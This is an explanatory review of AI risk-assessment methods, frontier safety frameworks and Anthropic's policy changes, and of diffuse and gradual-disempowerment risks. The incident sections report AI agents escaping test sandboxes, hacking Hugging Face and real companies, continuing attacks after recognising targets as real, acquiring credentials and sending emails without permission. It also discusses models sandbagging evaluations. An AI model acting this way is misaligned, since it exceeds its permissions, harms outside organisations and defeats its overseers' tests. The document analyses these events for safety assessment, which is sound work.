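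All else equal, the first group's estimate implies nearly twice as much damage as the second's. A more precise benchmark score would not resolve this difference, because the groups disagreed about what the score meant. Murray and colleagues say building more such puzzles won't help, and recommend tests closer to what attackers do.

The close agreement within groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the members of each group had discussed their estimates. One expert wrote that the discussion had led them to think more about whether the task resembled a real network. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have reported a much narrower range, and nobody would have known that another group of experts would disagree.

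### A direct test with novices

Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. An uplift study compares people who use an AI model with people who do the same work without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized uplift trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

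The trial tested whether people using a chatbot could carry out laboratory work, which a written benchmark cannot measure. A chatbot may answer questions about the work correctly while the person using it still fails to do it. An analyst who had assumed that chatbots with good test scores would quickly make novices competent in the laboratory should now consider that less likely, at least for the models in the trial.

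But a trial of this size could miss a fairly large effect. Suppose half of the 153 people had AI, and 10% of the people without it completed the tasks. If AI doubled the rate to 20%, the trial would find a significant difference less than half the time. The true rate with AI would have to be about 27% for the trial to detect the difference four times out of five. Doubling the chance of one step doubles the expected harm, so a null result may not rule out a worrying increase. It is also weak evidence about experts, who may need different help.

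The trial of mid-2025 models provides even less evidence about later models, because AI improves quickly. According to Murray and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the hacking tasks in Cybench in 2024, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. Those tasks don't test biology, but at that pace of progress, the trial cannot set an upper limit on how much help models give at the end of 2026, so it has to be repeated with newer models.

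The old result is still useful for checking predictions. If experts had predicted that mid-2025 models would triple novices' success, the trial would count against that prediction and against the same experts' reasoning about stronger models. Murray and colleagues want to publish such predictions before the results of uplift studies are known. They would then have a record of how accurate their method is.

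This kind of experiment can't test some steps. Researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers and randomly give half of them AI for a real espionage operation. In biology, causing an epidemic takes much more than completing a set of laboratory tasks, so an analyst would have to estimate the remaining steps another way.

### Bayesian networks and broad bands

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend using Bayesian networks to revise estimates as evidence comes in. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how variables influence each other, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on its causes. When an analyst learns something about one variable, a computer updates the probabilities of the others.

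Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model gives phishing gangs major help. If it does, there is a 60% chance that losses from phishing double within three months. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. Losses then double. The probability that the model is giving major help is now

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

The estimate has risen from 20% to 60%, which would also raise any estimate of harm that depends on it. The analysts can also work backwards by assuming that the risk has crossed the threshold at which it becomes intolerable and seeing which causes then become most likely.

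Jackson and colleagues contrast this approach with Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data, and with fault trees, which they consider too static. The contrast is a little overdrawn, because SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation inside a Bayesian network and fills gaps in its data with expert estimates. More importantly, SaferAI's networks follow the steps of particular attacks, while Jackson and colleagues want theirs to include defences and the wider circumstances, and to calculate the chance of crossing a threshold.

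A Bayesian network needs many more estimates when its variables have more causes. If a variable has five causes, and each can be low, medium or high, someone has to provide probabilities for 243 combinations. With ten causes, there are 59,049 combinations. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who adapt to each other.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods from nuclear engineering. Assessors start with what the AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace how each could lead to harm, and work back from possible harms to the features that would allow them. They then put each risk in a broad band instead of giving it a single number. Murray and colleagues report that the bands span orders of magnitude, and that the suggested formula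 for likelihood multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that any misuse causes harm.

Suppose an assessor puts the first chance between 10% and 100%, and each of the other two between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.001%, and multiplying the high ends gives 1%. This range is too wide for a regulator to judge whether the risk is below a limit of 0.1%.

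Starting from the system's features also helps assessors think of unprecedented harms. SaferAI's preference for common attacks makes this harder, as Murray and colleagues admit. They give the example of AI agents attacking self-driving vehicles with AI-powered worms. They object that the broader approach can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### Validation and other unsolved problems

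There is no good way to check the results of any of these methods, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that waiting for disasters to validate a model defeats its purpose. The experts did not resolve this problem.

They did suggest that analysts can partly check an estimate by changing each input to see how much the result changes, and by testing individual steps with uplift studies. Changing the inputs shows which errors would matter most, but not whether the analysts have made them. Two groups of analysts might also agree because they relied on the same bad data.

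Risk estimates are difficult to validate even for cyberattacks, where there are more data than in most areas. Sources disagree about how much damage attacks cause, and incident reports often do not show whether the attacker used AI. As more criminals use AI, analysts will also find it harder to estimate what would have happened without it.

Another problem with benchmarks is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. Every risk estimate based on its scores would then be too low, and running more simulations with the same scores would not reveal the error. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of missing a model's true abilities could outweigh every other uncertainty in the calculation. Using AI models as simulated experts adds to the concern, because they are similar to the models that may be dangerous.

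The workshop's experts also worried about scenarios that nobody had included. For simplicity, SaferAI's calculation gives omitted scenarios a probability of zero, and the nine cyber models were not meant to add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. This is a problem for anyone who wants to show that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound.

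Some harms do not fit the method, which requires an event that analysts can break into steps, a measurable harm and usually someone who causes it. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for bias or for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. The applicant rejected by forty employers' tools has suffered a measurable loss, but there is no attack to break into steps.

### What a written model is good for

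The main defence of these calculations is that people can find the mistakes in them. Almost any outcome fits a company's claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if its risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage hardly changes, the company has to explain which estimate was wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial increase in certain ransomware attacks per gang once AI can complete every task in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice, but it would be hard to prove that AI had caused it, because attackers' methods and the available models keep changing.

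Writing down the estimates also shows people what they disagree about. The two groups in the malware study could have argued for hours about whether AI is dangerous. Their numbers showed that they agreed fairly closely about the easiest task and disagreed about the hardest ones, and their written reasons showed why. Researchers could then design an experiment to test whether an AI that solves difficult puzzles also helps with realistic malware work. (They would have to do this safely.)

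Like a reactor's fault tree, a risk model can also help someone choose between safeguards when its total is unreliable. In the ransomware example, suppose the police could halve the number of gangs, or companies could install software that brings the chance of the last step back down from 0.3 to 0.1. The first measure would reduce the damage from $300 million to $150 million, and the second to $100 million. The second is better whether there are 100 gangs or 1,000, and whether an attack costs $5 million or $50 million. It stops being better only if the chance of the last step with AI is actually below 0.2, so that chance is the most useful one to measure for this choice.

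Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several models together. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first for preventing harm. A government could reasonably use that shared result to decide what to fund first. Two damage estimates below $1 billion would be a much weaker reason to license an AI system, since both models may have left out the same attack.

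## How frontier developers manage catastrophic risk

Frontier developers publish frontier safety frameworks and mostly avoid putting a number on the chance of catastrophe. These frameworks describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed.

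### From a capability to a decision

A typical framework is a set of conditional promises: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a rule about chemical and biological weapons that works roughly like this:

1. **Capability threshold.** The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that might do catastrophic damage, and to use it.
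2. **Evaluation.** The company tests the model and judges whether it has reached that point.
3. **Required safeguard.** If it has, the company runs filters that block dangerous requests, limits who can get an exemption, pays outsiders to find ways round the filters, and protects the model from thieves.
4. **Decision.** The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then report to the board.

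Capability thresholds let a company base its decisions on what it can test before release. It can test whether a model gives useful answers about viruses, but it can't observe how many people will try to misuse the model. A company that waited for accident data might also act too late.

The drawback is that a capability is only a source of risk, and the size of the risk also depends on how many people try to misuse it. Suppose 10,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, a filter stops 99.9% of them, and each of the ten who get through has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of a disaster is then about 1% a year. If 100,000 people try, it rises to almost 10% with the same model and filter.

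Under the standard risk management cycle, the company would have begun by stating how much risk it would accept. If its limit were a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster a year, the filter would have to stop 99.999% of the original 10,000 people. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether stopping 99.9% is good enough.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that some of the practices emerging at frontier developers conflict with established risk management and may undermine it. They distinguish these conflicts from questions that scientists haven't settled, and from cases where people agree on what to do but companies fail to do it. Misuse involves some of both of the latter problems, because methods for anticipating it are immature and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They map the open problems and deliberately leave the solutions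 to others.

### Grades for twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, updated March 2026) grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning behind the score and suggested improvements.

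Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion. It would get 51%:

| Area | Imaginary company | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
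| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 17% |

The median company could therefore almost triple its score by adopting its competitors' best practices. The largest gain would be in governance, possibly because other industries have long had established ways to appoint risk officers and run audits. The gain would be much smaller in analysis, where even the best practices combined score only 28%.

Most companies scored near zero on searching for unknown risks, because they work from a fixed list that includes biological weapons and hacking. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure either. On loss of control over a model, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

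The companies also left themselves a lot of discretion. They "may consider" pausing, for example, and often don't make clear who has the final say. Several measure their own risk against their competitors' risk, so if all of them become more dangerous together, none has to respond. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a post resembling an executive risk officer.

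The criteria follow an earlier proposal led by one of the graders, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could get a poor grade. The study also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but that doesn't excuse a company for failing to say who is allowed to stop a release.

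### What the grades show about conduct

A framework describes what a company intends to do, but the company can behave better or worse than that. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, tries to cover both intentions and behavior. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including the tests that companies had actually run and their record on whistleblowers. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the other five got a D- or an F. For their safety frameworks alone, the top four received a B-, C+, C and C-.

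According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a dangerous level. One reviewer complained of a "moving goalpost".

Vague wording can make it impossible to tell whether a company has kept its safety commitments. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, which OpenAI did not seem to have put in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. More precise wording would have made the dispute easier to settle.

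Even when reviewers grade companies on their conduct, they can miss the conduct that turns out to matter. The institute, which stopped collecting evidence on June 3, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of one of its tests and hacked another company. The reviewers had good reason to reward thorough testing, but a company can test its models thoroughly without containing them securely.

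### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for studying how reliable such promises are, because it is the oldest framework and the company has published every version. The 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

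Williams and Freund explain that even the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act.

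Other requirements loosened as well. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted there that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. The company judged that none of this had created much risk. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, saying the science was too immature to support one. These were minor breaches, and Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering them, but it dealt with several by relaxing the rule.

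In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasonably argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of ordinary users getting round the filters. Still, the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a limit it sets for itself.

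### Version 3.0 and its successors

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced much of this system. The company argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

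The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations to the industry. Anthropic will delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of its closest competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe.

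Anthropic has partly replaced its promise to pause with two new documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic can change. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also produce a Risk Report that describes the dangers, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. It must get outside review of a report only if the report both covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and is so heavily redacted that the public can't judge its conclusions.

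Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2, April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 26 | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
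| 3.4, July 8 | Rewrote the research threshold again; required at least 200 employees to see the full Risk Report, where previously all staff with regular clearance did; required Anthropic to disclose that it had redacted something |

Version 3.2 gave an outside review a second way to start, one that doesn't depend on management. The change to the research threshold in version 3.4 is harder to judge. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed, and AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the speed of progress, but the model has not crossed the threshold, because Anthropic wants to detect the point at which progress starts to run away. That may be the right thing to measure, though it also means a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers without triggering the rule. (A separate test covers models that could replace its entire research staff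 at a competitive cost.)

### The dispute over the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, argues that the old promises were distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have forced Anthropic to stop work for years, so its staff were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think the staff made unreasonable decisions.

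He also describes a "grey zone" missing from the original design. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the danger from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after much research, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. A company that paused in this situation would probably not persuade anyone else to pause, and might appear to be raising a false alarm.

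Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best when it set a difficult but achievable target. Making the filters hard to bypass required many departments to cooperate, and he believes they would not have managed it without the policy. The higher levels called for protection against the best-resourced states, which he thinks no company could achieve soon without something close to a pause. He does not believe voluntary policies can keep the risk low on their own.

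Williams and Freund first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when needed, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. However, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without being as transparent. They add that if this is a collective action problem, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation.

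The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He agrees that it was better to abandon the promises openly than to break them quietly later, but insists that they were promises. Some Anthropic employees had told critics that the conditions for a pause were very clear, and people had decided whether to support or work for the company partly because of this. Mowshowitz writes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that anyone who relies on them is trusting Anthropic's leaders to make good decisions. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at a significant sacrifice.

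The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Karnofsky, Williams and Freund, and Mowshowitz all doubt that Anthropic would have stopped work because of the old policy. If they are right, the 2023 policy never met the third condition for making a harm manageable, which is a binding limit, and version 3.0 removed only the appearance of one. The new version may well lead to franker assessments, as Karnofsky hopes. But a report that calls Anthropic's own models very dangerous would still alarm customers, investors and regulators, so some of the pressure he describes will remain.

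### Unjustified confidence

Both the old and the new policies assume that a developer can tell roughly how dangerous its models are. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025, disputes this. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects disaster if superintelligent AI is built with current knowledge.

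Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a careful person avoids the mines they can detect, tries to get better at detecting them, and allows for the ones they can't detect. The developers' frameworks did some work to avoid known risks, less to improve detection, and almost none to allow for undetected risks. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a risk is no reason to think the risk is small.

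They also object to companies treating a test result as the limit of what a model can do. A test shows that a model can do at least so much, and users may later get more out of it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and the tests would reveal this nine times out of ten. If the tests find nothing, there is still a 2.4% chance that it has crossed:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

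If the model can hide its abilities well enough to pass the tests half the time, the chance is 11%. A framework's finding that "the model has not crossed the threshold" would be the same in both cases.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish probabilities for all the dangers combined, including those nobody has thought of, and to stop building when the total is too high. One objection is that nobody knows how to calculate the chance of an unimagined disaster, and a made-up number could give false comfort. They reply that companies already rely on such a number implicitly, since continuing to build only makes sense if they think the chance is low enough. That seems right, and others could at least challenge a published guess, though it would be a poor basis for a precise legal limit. Anthropic's current policy partly follows this approach by requiring an overall assessment of the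 risk and a comparison with the benefits, but it doesn't require a probability.

### AI agents that got out of their tests

Several events in 2026 made it possible to compare the companies' assessments with what their models did. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to its security monitoring.

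The day before, OpenAI had also described pausing an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted on GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In September, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board.

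OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises against fictional targets. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside contractor had left them connected.

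The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, noted that its plan would then be wrong, and talked itself back into believing that everything was simulated. It put harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
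- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after breaking in.

Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the incidents, some of which dated from April. Spot checks would not have helped much, because someone who read 3,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had an 88% chance of missing all six.

The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that the full review missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had left out some test sessions, which it identified only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and said it found nothing else as serious.

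### What the earlier assessments had said

The companies had foreseen much of what their models could do. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes Anthropic's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which recorded that the model escaped a restricted environment when a tester told it to try, then went beyond its instructions by posting an account of the escape online. According to SOFX, an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that the model had occasionally sent emails without permission and had aggressively acquired login credentials. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.3-Codex in its "high" category for cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach.

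Developers' frameworks were less useful for foreseeing where these abilities would cause trouble. They concentrate on what users might do with a released model, so companies attach many of their safeguards to the release. During hacking tests, Anthropic turned off its public filters and monitoring to measure everything the model could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. It also admits that a test with only fictional targets had looked low-risk. In effect, the company had not properly assessed the risks of the test itself, although it had assessed the model.

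When Anthropic assessed the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, its assessors did not know that an early version of the model had broken into other organisations' systems in January. On February 10, the company published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. It also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, while admitting that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. The January incident doesn't prove that the assessors' conclusion was wrong. SecurityWeek reports that the model consistently treated the attack as part of an authorised exercise and repeatedly tried to abandon the task. But the company's own logs contained unread evidence about how the model behaves outside a sealed test.

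Anthropic regards its three July cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had been given false information and were pursuing their assigned task. This is fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had worked out that the company was real. The unreleased model's better behaviour is encouraging, although, as Anthropic points out, one case is very little evidence. Anthropic has since agreed to an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that European regulators are considering formal investigations of both companies.

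None of these incidents came close to catastrophe, so they can't show whether the companies' judgements about catastrophic risk are right. They do provide evidence about the safeguards those judgements depend on, because two leading developers wrongly believed that their test environments were sealed. But sharing findings helped within days, while the mistakes were still small enough to learn from. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI had published its own, and Anthropic urged other companies to carry out the same search.

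### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the risk of a sudden jump

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known kinds.

Anthropic had rewritten the higher threshold in May. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a team that already had some experts make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Under version 3.4, the weapon only has to be about as damaging as COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The new definition covers less destructive weapons but seems to require a more capable model, so it is hard to say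 whether it is stricter overall.

No company can test this directly, because doing so would mean letting a team try to build such a weapon. Trials with novices are more relevant to the lower threshold. For the higher one, the company has to test parts of the work and ask specialists to interpret the results.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that tests like these would catch a step change in advance. If models improve gradually, the company can watch the scores approach the danger point and prepare, but reassuring results from one model give no warning that the next will be much better. The safety margin required by the 2023 policy was meant to address this problem. When Anthropic explained in 2024 why it had not met that requirement, it said the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly, and that it might need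 quantitative predictions later.

Outside testers might notice something a company's own staff missed, but they need access. In September, Infosecurity Magazine cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given its previous model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK's AI Security Institute before release.

Even if the tests do catch the jump, Anthropic has promised only to extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more topics and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting such weapons early. It recommends that developers across the industry be able to argue convincingly that even a well-funded group could not reliably get round the filters or steal the model, but it does not promise to meet that more demanding standard on its own.

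## Harms spread across many systems and many years

Frontier developers assess one model at a time, and most of the forms, audits and risk models that governments and researchers have produced work the same way. Assessing systems individually makes sense when a single system could cause the whole harm, but when thousands of systems each cause a little, the total harm can be very large even if every assessment is accurate. SaferAI does not claim that its method works for diffuse risks like these.

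### How small harms add up

Suppose a regulator investigates any AI product that causes more than $10 million of harm a year. Accountants would call this cut-off a materiality limit. If 1,000 products each cause $2 million of harm a year, mostly as small losses of time and money, the regulator investigates none of them. Together they cause $2 billion of harm a year, 200 times the limit.

Lowering the limit to $1 million would catch all 1,000 products. But if companies offered the same services as 10,000 smaller products, each would cause $200,000 of harm and again fall below the limit. A very low limit would also overwhelm the regulator with reports on products that cause little harm even in total.

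The $2 billion figure leaves out any harm from products affecting each other. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 products, and a test of one product on its own covers none of them. If each pair caused only $10,000 of harm, perhaps because two pricing programs kept pushing each other's prices up, that would add about $5 billion.

The applicant rejected by forty employers has a similar problem. Suppose each application normally has a 5% chance of leading to an interview, and each employer's ranking tool marks down career gaps, which cuts the chance to 4%. The impact ratio is 0.8, so every tool just passes the four-fifths rule. If the forty decisions are independent, the chance of getting no interviews rises from 13% (0.95^40) to 20% (0.96^40).

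If all forty employers instead buy the same tool, and it gives the applicant the same result every time, the applicant gets either forty interviews or none, with a 96% chance of none. Each employer's audit would still show a 4% selection rate.

Yearly assessments can miss slow harms in much the same way. Suppose a hospital's software reads more scans every year, so trainee radiologists get 3% less practice each year than the year before. If the hospital investigates only when practice falls by more than 5% in a year, it will never investigate, even though trainees will get 37% less practice after fifteen years than at the start. Comparing each year with a fixed starting year would trigger an investigation in the second year, and this is easy to do if the hospital has kept the old figures.

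### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some philosophers and AI researchers think many small harms could together end civilisation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the "decisive" type, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. In the "accumulative" type, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

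Kasirzadeh illustrates the second version with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

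A risk register would probably list the cyberattack, but the assessor would have to judge its severity, which depends on what else has gone wrong. Suppose a blackout of this size has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a permanent collapse in a healthy society and a 1-in-100 chance in a badly weakened one. An assessor who looked only at the grid would miss this hundredfold increase in risk, because neither the grid nor the attackers would have changed.

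One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it does little to show that the damage is irreversible.

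Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring for critical thresholds and early warning signs. But Kasirzadeh leaves locating those thresholds to other research, and acknowledges that it is still unclear which signals would show that a collapse was near. Until somebody answers these questions, the accumulative hypothesis is a reason to collect data, but regulators can't use it to decide when to step in.

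Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in Kasirzadeh's scenarios hardly fight back. The feedback loops in these scenarios make each problem worse, whereas in history people have also organised, protested and changed course. The objection is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but the 2040 scenario does contain very little effective opposition.

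Jedlička's alternative isn't necessarily safer. People act on what they believe is coming, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can lead customers to withdraw their money and make it fail. For the same reason, Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the AI exists. An assessment of an existing product would not cover that upheaval.

### Gradual disempowerment

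Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower way for people to lose control, which needs no cyberattack and no AI that plots against anyone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well. One reason is that people steer them, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. The other reason is that these systems need people's labour and thinking. A government that lives on income tax has to keep its workers reasonably healthy and content.
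3. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments come under pressure to replace people, and competitors overtake those that refuse.
4. As the systems need people less, they have less reason to serve them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could afford to ignore its citizens.
5. Losses in one area spread to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
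6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and might not even be able to secure what they need to survive.

People might not notice these harms for a long time. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, most people get richer, so GDP and living standards would look excellent even as the share of the economy that people control shrinks towards zero. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

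Each step would probably pass an impact assessment. Suppose a company replaces its accountants with software. The assessor would check that the accounts are accurate, the data is secure and the accountants got their redundancy pay. The form would have no question about whether people in general were losing bargaining power, and replacing one company's accountants would make almost no difference to that.

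*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows a small version of this problem in simulation. It placed an AI assistant, a user and a bystander in the same environment and tested whether helping the user left the bystander less able to influence events. This happened in 27% to 96% of the generated settings, depending on the assistant's objective. An assessor who asked only the user would not have learned about the effect on the bystander. The simulated worlds were simple, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens to real people.

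#### Objections to the argument

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, grants that people may stop earning wages but argues that some would still own the companies, land and computers. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax any income the AI systems earned. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have every reason to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. On this view, the more likely danger is that a small group of people ends up with nearly all the power. The notes give a rough guess that total disempowerment with well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

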